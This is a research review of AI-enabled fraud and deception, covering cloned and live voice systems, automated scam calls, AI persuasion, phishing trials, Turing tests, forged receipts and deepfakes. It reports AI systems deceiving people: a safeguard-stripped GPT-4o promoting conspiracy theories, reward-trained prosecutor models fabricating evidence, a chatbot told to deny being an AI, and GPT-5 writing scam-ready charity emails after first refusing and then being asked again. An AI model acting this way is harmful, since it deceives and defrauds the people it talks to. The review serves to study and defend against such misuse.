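The hardest part of passing for human is keeping up a conversation, which recorded clips don't test. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking to nine speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an online game, 397 players then made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was human. They judged the AI systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The systems scored close to human level on logic and memory, but their mechanical rhythm, lack of hesitations and breaths,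 weak emotion and artificial personality gave them away.

Li and colleagues also had text-to-speech programs perform entire scripted dialogues, and players took these for human more often than most of the live systems. So the live systems seemed less human partly because they did not respond the way a person would, not just because of how they sounded.

These results are probably out of date for the best systems. The players finished judging dialogues by September 2025, ten months before GPT-Live came out, and both GPT-Live and Dessa produce many of the reactions that the older systems lacked. Li and colleagues also made the test easier for the systems by evening out the gaps between turns and dropping many of the human dialogues that contained interruptions. In a real call, slow replies would have exposed the older systems even sooner. Restoring the gaps and interruptions would hurt full-duplex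 models much less.

Listeners in all of these tests also knew that some voices might be artificial, whereas someone answering the phone at work is not usually listening for that.

### Copying a particular voice

Copying a specific person's voice takes an additional step. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* explains that a cloning system turns a recording into a numerical summary of the speaker's voice, then feeds that summary and a text into a speech generator. Without the summary, the generated speech still sounds human but doesn't sound like any particular person. The survey also describes voice conversion, which changes a live speaker's voice into someone else's but keeps the words. With conversion, a human impostor carries on the conversation while the software changes only the voice.

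Clones are usually good but imperfect copies. According to the survey, models that minimize their average error tend towards an average voice and lose some of what is distinctive about a speaker. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 people whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker, and collected 124,876 judgments. The voices belonged to 100 public figures, and the clones came from Cartesia Sonic 3, a recent commercial system. Listeners accepted a clone as the person it copied 59% of the time.

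This looks much worse than the roughly 80% that Barrington and colleagues reported. But Tang and Groh's listeners also had trouble with real voices, and often thought that two genuine recordings of one person came from different people:

| Pair of recordings | Judged the same person: Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Judged the same person: Tang and Groh (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
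| Same person, both real | 100% | 69% |
| Same person, one a clone | 83% | 59% |
| Two different people, both real | 11% | 26% |

A fairer measure places the clone's score on a scale where 0% is the score of a different person and 100% is the score of the real speaker. On this scale, clones reached 81% in the first study and 77% in the second. Although the studies used different cloning systems and different kinds of recording, both suggest that a clone reproduces about four-fifths of what listeners use to recognize a voice.

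Neither study shows how well voice clones fool a victim's family. In about 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener did not correctly name the speaker, and people match unfamiliar voices less accurately than they recognize familiar ones. A mother might notice flaws in a clone of her son's voice that a stranger would miss. But she would hear it over the phone, possibly in a panic, and neither experiment tested those conditions.

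Because voice cloning is a separate step, a developer can leave it out. OpenAI restricts GPT-Live to a set of predefined voices, has safeguards against imitating real people, and has watermarked its supported audio since late July 2026. Restricting the voices makes it harder to impersonate someone's boss or daughter, but it doesn't stop a caller from falsely claiming to work for a bank.

### Automated scam calls

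Mistaking an AI voice for a human is only one step towards giving it information. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would disclose information in automated calls to 240 volunteers. The volunteers played employees of an invented company who had access to both sensitive and harmless information. The researchers split them into four groups and gave each group a more explicit warning about phone fraud than the last.

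Overall, 52% of participants gave away sensitive information. The share was 77% among those who received no warning and 33% among those who received the strongest warning, so the strongest warning prevented more than half of the disclosures. About 68% found the conversation realistic. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16. That is many times the 2.5 cents per payment in Squire's later text experiment, but far less than most people would be paid for the same time.

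The volunteers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have thought that answering questions was part of the role. Figueiredo and colleagues caution against applying the percentages to real victims. The effect of the warnings is probably more reliable than the overall success rate, because all four groups took part in the same role-play.

People who found the calls realistic were also more likely to give information away. Croucher's argument about robotic voices depends on this link, but it is only a correlation. A trusting person might both rate the call as realistic and answer the questions, whatever the voice sounded like. To settle whether the voice made the difference, an experimenter would have to use the same script with a natural and a mechanical voice and compare how many people complied.

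There is also some evidence that voice agents are less persuasive than people. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which AI agents were less effective than humans at collecting debts by phone. Collecting a debt is a different task from stealing a password, but both involve pressing a reluctant stranger to do something.

### Hearing emotion and performing it

Block argues that voice AI is unsafe because it can barely detect emotion. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou tested a very similar claim on four commercial systems: GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. In the test calls, the caller's tone contradicted their words. All four systems acted on the words rather than the tone. They ended calls with people who were crying but insisted that nothing was wrong, approved bank transfers that callers authorized in frightened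 voices, and enrolled customers whose agreement was clearly sarcastic.

Block is therefore right about the danger, but an inability to hear tone mostly does not explain it. When the researchers asked directly how the caller sounded, three of the four systems reliably identified the distress, fear or sarcasm, but they did not use this information when choosing what to do. Instructions to pay attention to the caller's delivery helped only partly and inconsistently. The systems also relied on words when guessing a speaker's age. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026) notes that most of them mistook an older adult reading a child's script for a child.

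The experiment used synthetic callers and ran each condition only five times, so it can't show how often such failures happen in practice. It did not include GPT-Live or Dessa. Dessa may do better, since it has no transcript to rely on, but Block's recordings don't test this. They show Dessa sounding empathetic, and a model could sound empathetic to a distressed caller and still end the call.

The safety benefit that Block describes comes from detecting emotion in speech and acting on it, so even a system with a flat voice could provide it. The risk of deception comes mainly from producing emotional speech, which doesn't require detecting emotion. In the experiment, a text-to-speech program that takes no audio input produced the voices of the frightened and tearful callers, and three of the four systems identified the emotion.

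A developer who wants a safer health line doesn't need to give it a voice that can cry. Hearing emotion and expressing it may be harder to separate in a model like Dessa, which learned both from the same recordings. Its developers would probably have to suppress the expression after training, and nobody knows yet how much of its ability to hear emotion would remain.

Detecting emotion in speech can also help fraudsters. A scammer's model that detected doubt in a victim's voice could adjust when it reassures and when it pushes, much as workers in scam compounds already watch for sceptical replies. But banks could use the same ability to protect customers. If a customer sounds terrified while authorizing a transfer, a criminal on another line may be telling her what to say, and a system that detected her fear could hold the payment.

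## Fluent text and persuasive conversation

Text systems could pass for people well before speech systems could, because they didn't have to imitate breathing or speech rhythm. Better text can mean several improvements, each of which helps both honest and dishonest writers in its own way.

AI help with grammar is most useful to people writing in a second language. It lets an employer judge a foreign nurse's application on her experience rather than her grammar. It also helps fraudsters. The scam-compound workers in the study by Gressel and colleagues could use ChatGPT to write to targets in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Bad grammar was never a fair warning sign of fraud, since it also cast suspicion on honest non-native speakers.

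Rewriting an angry letter in a more suitable tone can help it get a reply. Workers in the compounds asked for styles such as "upper-class professional".

Personal details make an honest message relevant, as when a clinic's reminder names the right appointment. In a fraudulent message, they also suggest that the sender knows the recipient. Conversation lets a tutor respond to what a student has said, and it lets a fraudster answer each doubt as it comes up.

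Correct grammar and a suitable tone mainly remove the cues people use to spot deception. Personal details and conversation can also change what people believe and do, and experimenters have measured this effect in both honest and dishonest persuasion.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Attempts to correct conspiracy theories usually have modest effects, especially on committed believers. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a short conversation with an AI model did much better, reducing belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments. They repeated the work with 2,193 Americans to find out why the conversations were more effective (*Just the Facts*, 2026).

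Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained their reasons. A model restated the belief in a sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. They then discussed it with an AI that argued against it and rated it again. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. In the control group, where people talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, it fell by 1.4 points. About 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

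The other experiment, which used GPT-4, removed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version reduced belief by 10.9 points. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the reduction was only 3.8 points. Halving the length of its replies, presenting the exchange as a debate, and announcing beforehand that it would try to change people's minds made no detectable difference. These comparisons could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so some of these features may still matter.

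The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from relevant facts. Rapport and storytelling did not replace them, and a system doesn't need to seem human to correct false beliefs.

Conversation with an AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The ordinary GPT-4o had almost the same effect, but GPT-5.2 nearly always refused to promote a theory.

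People also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more than it did among people whose AI argued against the theory. User ratings would therefore have favoured the deceptive system, perhaps partly because it was agreeing with something people already half believed.

A second conversation that corrected the false claims reduced belief to below its starting level. This is encouraging, but a real deceiver wouldn't arrange a correction.

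### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 models that was trying to move them towards a set position, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

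The researchers varied the model's size, its post-training (training after the initial phase), its instructions, and what it knew about the user. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, using another AI system whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
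| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.6 | Higher, when post-training was the same |
| Choosing the replies that a second model predicted would persuade most (open-weight models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on past conversations that had persuaded people (open-weight models) | +0.3, not statistically significant | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
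| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Personalizing the argument | +0.4 | Not reported |

The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In relative terms, post-training increased persuasion by up to 51%, and the best instructions increased it by 27%.

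Those instructions simply told the model to provide information. They worked better than storytelling, appeals to moral values, and a method of sympathetic listening that political canvassers use. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the same explanation. Limiting how much the AI could write reduced its persuasiveness to the level of the human experts, and the humans who made more claims were also more persuasive.

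A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so the message had 66% to 71% of the effect of a conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a single message about a person's conspiracy theory had about 79% of the effect of a conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion.

Overall, the fact-check rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of settings would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. By this estimate, someone talking to the most persuasive AI would hear between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and about three times as many accurate claims.

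### Whether persuasion requires inaccuracy

On political issues, inaccurate claims seem to be a side effect of making many claims rather than something that helps persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims.

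GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories, by contrast, was largely separable from its ability to debunk them. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its ability to promote conspiracies fell by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its ability to debunk them fell only from 12.9 to 11.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

The results are compatible if people are persuaded by being given many relevant claims. On a contested political question, both sides can usually find plenty of true facts, so inventing claims adds little. A false conspiracy theory has far fewer true facts in its favour, so a model that makes only true claims soon runs short of them. If so, having to be accurate mostly limits people arguing for something false.

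Training can still push a model towards inaccuracy, even when true arguments would work. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with another AI model as the juror. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so inventions were easy to spot. When the reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards conviction, the models became much more persuasive, but against a juror who was hard to convince, fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six.

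Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not favor them over fabrications. After training, the models were also worse at identifying their own invented claims, which suggests that some of the fabrication was error rather than strategy.

Wei and colleagues then tried to train models to be both persuasive and honest. The most successful approach combined guidance on acceptable tactics, a few clean examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. It gave a better balance than any single measure, roughly matching OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although some trade-off remained. The jurors were AI models, so the experiment didn't measure how persuasive the retrained models would be to people.

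This evidence suggests that most of the observed link between persuasion and inaccuracy comes from how developers optimize and instruct their models. But avoiding false statements does not prevent all deception. Even under the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, while only about 6% of its checkable claims were clearly false. Selective or misleading use of true statements probably explains much of the rest of this increase. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had language models argue for true or false positions, and one analysis linked successful persuasion to flattery and misleading statements. However, the models may have flattered people who were already agreeing, so it isn't clear that the flattery persuaded anyone.

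Instructing a model to be accurate also helps only if the deceiver doesn't control its instructions. A company can give its own chatbot this instruction, but someone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

### Phishing trials

A phishing email only has to get someone to click a link. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving each recipient a unique link to a harmless page.

| Trial | Recipients | Type of email | Clicked |
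| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 112 people | Ordinary phishing (control) | 19–28% |
| | | Written by GPT-4 | 30–44% |
| | | Designed by people | 69–79% |
| 2024 | 101 people recruited around universities | Ordinary phishing (control) | 12% |
| | | Written by human experts | 54% |
| | | Personalized by AI | 54% |
| | | Personalized by AI with human help | 56% |
| 2025 | 108 older volunteers | Written by AI, no control group | 11% |
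| 2026 | 7,741 university staff | Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| | | Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| | | Personalized by AI | 10.4% |
| | | Personalized by a person | 24.2% |

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reported the earliest of these trials, in which emails that people designed using a set of rules for deceptive messages easily beat GPT-4's. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, journal version 2026) reported the next trial, which first appeared in December 2024. By then, an AI tool that researched each target online and wrote an email tailored to them did as well as human experts.

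The exact tie at 54% means little because, if the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 25 people, giving a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The click rates are also probably higher than they would be in real life, because participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field.

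The 2025 trial tested phishing emails on older people, who lose a great deal of money to online fraud. In Heiding and Lermen (2025), *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 108 volunteers from two organizations for seniors in California received one to three emails each, and 12 clicked on at least one. Reuters journalists who worked with Heiding on the test said they had chatbots write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work. Carrier Management (2025) republished their account.

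Reuters also reports that employees fall for 5.8% of the test emails their companies send them, according to the security firm Proofpoint. That figure is a share of emails, so it can't be compared directly with the trial's 11%, which is a share of people. The seniors clicked on 12 of 268 emails, or 4.5%. The trial therefore shows that AI emails can fool older people, but gives no reason to think they do so more often than ordinary phishing.

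The strongest evidence comes from Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They ran their trial as part of a German university's regular security training, so staff knew that a test was coming. Starting from nothing but an email address, small models on the researchers' own computer searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email. (The paper gives the click rate as 10.0%, which counts emails that never arrived. The table counts only delivered ones.)

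Fluent writing alone made no difference here, as generic emails written by AI and by humans did about equally well. Personal detail did help: among staff with public information online, generic emails got clicks from about 6% on average, and personalization slightly less than doubled that rate. Czybik and colleagues say it almost tripled the rate, but this overstates the effect, because most people who received generic emails had no public information online and seem to have clicked less anyway.

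However, only 6.3% of the people with the longest profiles clicked, compared with more than 12% of the others. The models tended to paraphrase and drift off topic when given a long profile, so the email contained fewer recognizable facts. People with a large public presence may also be more careful.

The human writer, a senior researcher with phishing expertise, got more than twice as many clicks as the AI but spent seven minutes on each email, or 29 minutes per click. The AI emails cost about three cents each, or 29 cents per click, which makes it practical to send a personal message to everyone in an organization. Czybik and colleagues used models far weaker than the best commercial ones, so an attacker with stronger models would probably do better.

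Personal detail added less than half a percentage point to political persuasion, but it has a larger effect on phishing, probably because it mainly supports a false belief about who the sender is. An invitation that mentions a researcher's actual field gives some evidence that it comes from a real conference, whereas a voter's age or party is no evidence of whether a policy is good.

### Passing for a person

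In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and decides which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports results from 1,023 five-minute games with students and online workers. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

But GPT-4.5 did this only with detailed instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When it had instructions to convince the judge that it was human but no character to play, judges picked it 36% of the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the figure was 56% with the character and 38% without. GPT-4o, also without a character, got 21%, about the same as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

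The traits that make a chatbot seem human are partly different from those that make it useful. Judges who decided a partner was human because it did not know something were right more often than most. A help desk chatbot that feigned ignorance and wrote in slang would annoy customers, so an honest developer has little reason to add these traits, but a deceiver can add them with a paragraph of instructions. They may be less necessary when people aren't looking for a machine, as in Yan and colleagues' group tasks, where participants often mistook undisclosed AI teammates for humans.

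Romance-baiting requires keeping up a deception for weeks. Gressel and colleagues tested a shorter version in a week-long trial. The 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one human and one AI, and thought both were human. They trusted the AI more and felt a stronger connection with it. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Roughly ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI, compared with roughly four (18%) for the human.

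The difference is striking, but the sample is tiny and the human and AI partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their jobs, whereas real scammers have months of practice and much stronger incentives. The AI had no other tasks competing with the chats, which may explain why participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

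The volunteers' comments suggest that the AI gained their trust by being pleasant to talk to. One called it a very good listener who "made me feel heard and understood". Another began to suspect it was an AI because its answers were so kind, but believed it when it claimed to be typing between work projects. When the AI forgot a participant's name, it apologized for being forgetful and carried on. A lonely person might want the same attention and kindness from an honest AI companion, so a developer could not remove them without making that companion worse. The false human identity is easier to remove, because the researchers had to tell the AI to deny being an AI.

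### The same words from a different sender

A fraudster's payment reminder can have the same wording as a bank's, in which case the harm comes from who sent it and where the link goes. In the Reuters investigation, xAI's chatbot Grok wrote one email inviting older people to read heartwarming stories about a charity called the Silver Hearts Foundation. The charity did not exist, but a real one could have sent the same text honestly.

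There is a limit to what anyone can achieve by controlling the text of messages. Heiding and Lermen argue that a message's intention generally cannot be determined from its content alone. In a separate test of a university's commercial spam filter, Czybik and colleagues found that it flagged only one of 3,949 phishing emails.

Filters detect fraud better when it requires threatening or otherwise unusual language. Gressel and colleagues ran AI-generated scam conversations through Llama Guard 3, Meta's tool for detecting harmful content. It flagged 98% of the tax scams, which typically use urgent threats, but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and it flagged those for the wrong reasons. The early weeks of a romance scam contain little except friendly conversation.

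Heiding and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already an old model when the paper came out, classified 381 emails with 97% accuracy and flagged no legitimate ones as phishing. So a model can recognize the phishing emails that people currently send, many of which contain a suspicious request or an odd address. But an attacker can run the same model and rewrite an email until the model no longer flags it. As honest and fraudulent emails become more alike, their wording also gives any detector less evidence to tell them apart.

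The same difficulty arises in refusing to write such messages. When a reporter asked GPT-5 for emails to deceive older people, it refused. But after the reporter said "Please help", it wrote three fundraising emails for a fictional charity, with places to insert links. A model that refused to write those emails would also have to refuse requests from many real charities.

A better defence uses information from outside the message. An email system can check who controls the sending address, and a company can require a second login step so that a stolen password isn't enough to log in. For long conversations, Gressel and colleagues suggest looking at how the relationship develops, since rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments is suspicious even if each message is harmless on its own.

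## Documents, images and video that used to serve as proof

Someone who doubts a message can ask for proof, such as a receipt, a photograph or a video call. Evidence can persuade because it shows effort, as a cover letter does when it discusses the job in detail, or because most people would struggle to forge it, as with a bank statement. AI weakens both kinds of evidence by reducing the effort and skill needed to write or forge such documents.

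### What a cover letter used to show

The best evidence on effort comes from Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short online jobs where applicants name a price and write a short letter. In April 2023, the site gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a letter for a particular job with one click. Employers could not see who had used it.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared members who had access to the tool with those who did not, across 5.8 million applications. Using the tool raised a letter's overlap with the job post by 1.31 standard deviations, and people who had written poorly tailored letters gained the most. Access also raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, by 5.2%, although this estimate is fragile.

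In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert studied the same site from January 2021 to July 2024. Their sample covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. They had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, mostly on evidence that the writer had read the post and understood the task. A letter nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

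Before ChatGPT came out, an application letter that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting their bid by $25.67, when the average bid was $149. Good English and a professional tone made no detectable difference on their own. Employers seem to have valued the attention an applicant gave to the job post. Workers who spent longer on a letter tailored it better, and those whose letters scored higher were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Sending a useful signal took very little effort, since the average applicant spent only a minute and a half reading the post and writing the letter.

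By mid-2024 the same improvement in a letter was worth $14.85, and letters no longer predicted who would do the job well. Letters from the site's own tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all letters before ChatGPT. Their scores varied more than before, but employers could learn little about a worker from the differences. The time a worker spent on an application still predicted good work almost as strongly as before, but the letter no longer showed how much time that was.

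To estimate the harm this could do, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT and then simulated it without cover letters. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth of ability won jobs 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth won them 14% more often. Employers had few other ways to identify able workers, because reputation and other visible traits explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage when employers relied more on price. Average wages fell by 5%, but employers were about as well off as before because cheaper work made up for worse hires.

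Real employers adapted, whereas the simulation assumes that letters become useless and nothing replaces them. Cui and colleagues found that after the tool's launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, while the correlation between reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring or wages in the first five months. But tailoring also lost value in letters written without the tool, so newcomers who write every letter by hand get less credit for it and have no reputation to make up for it.

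Most of these workers deceived nobody about their skills. But employers had taken a tailored letter as a sign that a person had read the job post closely, and that was often no longer true. Most workers submitted the tool's draft with little or no editing. Those who edited for longer received more job offers.

### How software came to make convincing documents

Most image models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the description remains. Early versions drew convincing faces, but the text on signs was gibberish. They worked on a compressed version of the picture, in which small letters lose their shape, and the component that encoded the prompt preserved a word's general meaning better than its spelling.

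Developers have since added stronger language models to interpret the prompt and larger networks to draw the picture. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators available by October 2026, reports that current products can plan a page layout and write in several languages, and that some reason or search the web before they draw. Users can add paper texture just by asking for creases, shadows and a tilted camera. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in 2025, the technology site The Decoder used it to produce a receipt from an invented bar, shown in the article *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier*.

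Honest users wanted these improvements. A restaurant can mock up a menu, and a charity can translate a form without redrawing it. Models that keep a face or product the same across pictures help with storyboards and brand design. Wu and colleagues rely mostly on developers' own descriptions of what the products can do, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

An image generator that can write legible text on a menu can also write it on a receipt, and it would be hard to remove the second ability without losing the first. Similarly, a tool that can change the date on a poster can change the date on an invoice. A less obvious problem is that generators can keep an object consistent across several images. Photographs of the same damaged car used to support one another, but now they may all come from one reference image.

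### Testing people and software on forged documents

*GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) mixed 935 receipts made by OpenAI's models with 300 genuine ones. Thirty people rated how real the receipts looked on a scale of 1 to 5, typically spending 14 seconds on each. The researchers counted a score of 3 or below as "fake". Five AI models judged the same images directly as real or fake.

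In the table, sensitivity (d′) is calculated from the published rates. The last column assumes, for illustration, that 5% of the receipts an office gets are fake.

| Judge | Fakes flagged | Genuine receipts flagged | d′ | Flagged receipts that would really be fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 77% | 12% | 1.9 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 7% | 3.4 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% | 2% | 2.9 | 65% |
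| GPT-5 Nano | 53% | 6% | 1.7 | 33% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 1.8 | 6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11% | 2% | 0.9 | 26% |

People were much better at spotting fake receipts than they usually are at spotting cloned voices, but at the assumed rate of fraud, three out of four receipts they flagged would be genuine. An employer might reasonably prefer Gemini to Claude because Gemini flags far fewer genuine receipts, although it misses more fakes.

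Human ratings separated real receipts from fakes more widely than any model's ratings did. The best models still gave more accurate verdicts, mainly because they checked the sums. Claude reported that the prices did not add up in 97% of the AI-made receipts, whereas the human raters were told to judge only appearance.

This advantage may not last, because a forger can calculate the total in a spreadsheet before generating the receipt image. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best detectors would still catch most of the fakes, partly because many had implausible addresses such as "Anytown, USA", but a careful forger would fix those too. The fakes may also have been easier to spot than they would be in a real expenses office, because the genuine receipts came from public collections and covered a wider range of countries.

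Forgers can also edit a genuine file instead of generating a picture. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms belonging to one person. AI agents rewrote the names, addresses and account numbers inside the PDFs to create three fictitious loan applicants, but didn't change the amounts, dates or layout. Three people who had reviewed loans before each examined one applicant's documents, without knowing they had been altered.

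Of the reviewers' 132 judgments, 115 were "clear" and only 14 identified a real sign of forgery. All 14 concerned mismatched numbers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement. Several times the reviewers thought a savings statement looked cropped or edited, but the genuine statements looked the same. They found no sign of forgery in the 31 files whose numbers were consistent, so if a forger gets the numbers right, there may be nothing for a reader to notice.

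Three reviewers are too few to show how well the profession does. The study also included no genuine files, so it couldn't measure how often the reviewers would have raised false alarms. They received $25 or $30 to read more than 40 documents and had only the documents to go on, whereas a lender could contact the bank. Both this study and the receipt study have ties to Scam.ai, a detection company that stands to gain if people think human review is unreliable.

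Some practitioners are less worried. One contributor to *Expenses fraud*, published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), had "yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would genuinely fool me". This is weak evidence, because someone fooled by a fake receipt would not know it. The same contributor argues more convincingly that AI adds little risk for companies that approve claims without proper checks, because they were already vulnerable to fraud.

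Specialized software for detecting AI-generated images also has difficulty with documents. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested such programs by AUC, the probability that a program rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine image. Average AUC was more than 7% lower for documents than for ordinary pictures, and training the programs on documents recovered only part of the loss.

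Identity documents are harder to fake. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested several publicly available models and found that they copied the general look of the documents but not the structural and forensic details. It concludes that people may be overestimating the risk. This is more reassuring for a border officer, who can hold the card and tilt it, than for a website that opens accounts and may see only a photograph of it.

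There is some evidence that criminals use AI to fake identity documents. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network said that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, often altered or invented identity documents meant to get through customer checks. Wu and colleagues also cite Chinese press reports from April 2026 about people altering images of identity documents by chatting with an image model. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of this kind of fraud, warns of a gap between detectors' performance on benchmarks and in use.

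Insurers face the same problem with photographs of damage. Australian insurers say their defences have not kept pace with doctored photos and invented paperwork, according to *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (Insurance Business, 2026). *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that Aviva stopped record levels of claims fraud in Britain in 2025, as fraudsters increasingly used AI-generated images and documents. The record could also mean that Aviva is catching a larger share of fraud.

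The Association of British Insurers says its industry detected £1.34 billion in bogus claims in 2025 (Hughes, 2026, *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals pursue higher-value claims*). That total covers fraud of every kind and does not show how much involved AI.

The best way to verify many documents is to check a separate source. Wu and colleagues give the example of a fake payment screenshot, which costs a company money only if its staff accept it without checking the transaction records.

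### From face swaps to video calls

The face swaps that became known as deepfakes in 2017 needed many pictures of both people. To put a politician's face on an actor, a neural network worked out the actor's pose and expression in each frame, then drew the politician's face to match. The result often flickered or broke up when the head turned or a hand crossed the face, and the forger had to supply the voice separately.

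By 2025, video generators could make a whole scene from a written description. Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, both released that year, produced speech and other sounds in sync with the picture, and rival products did the same by 2026. These models process many frames together, which helps keep a face stable as it moves.

Live face replacement resembles older face swaps but has to run much faster. At 30 frames a second, the software has about 33 milliseconds to find the face in each frame, redraw it and blend it in. Some tools need only one photograph of the target. A human impostor speaks, and can use voice conversion to match the target's voice.

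Honest users want many of the same capabilities. Dubbing software can change a speaker's lips to match a translation, so people can watch a lecture in their own language without being distracted by a mismatch. A company that uses an avatar in its training videos can update them by editing the script instead of filming again. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) also mentions film scenes with actors who have died.

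Matching lip movements to speech is useful for both dubbing and fabricating speeches. Beneficial and deceptive uses are easier to separate when it comes to copying a real person, because a training video can use an invented face. A lecturer who wants their lecture dubbed needs their own face in the video, but they can give permission.

The best-known video-call fraud happened in early 2024 at Arup, a British engineering company. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million.

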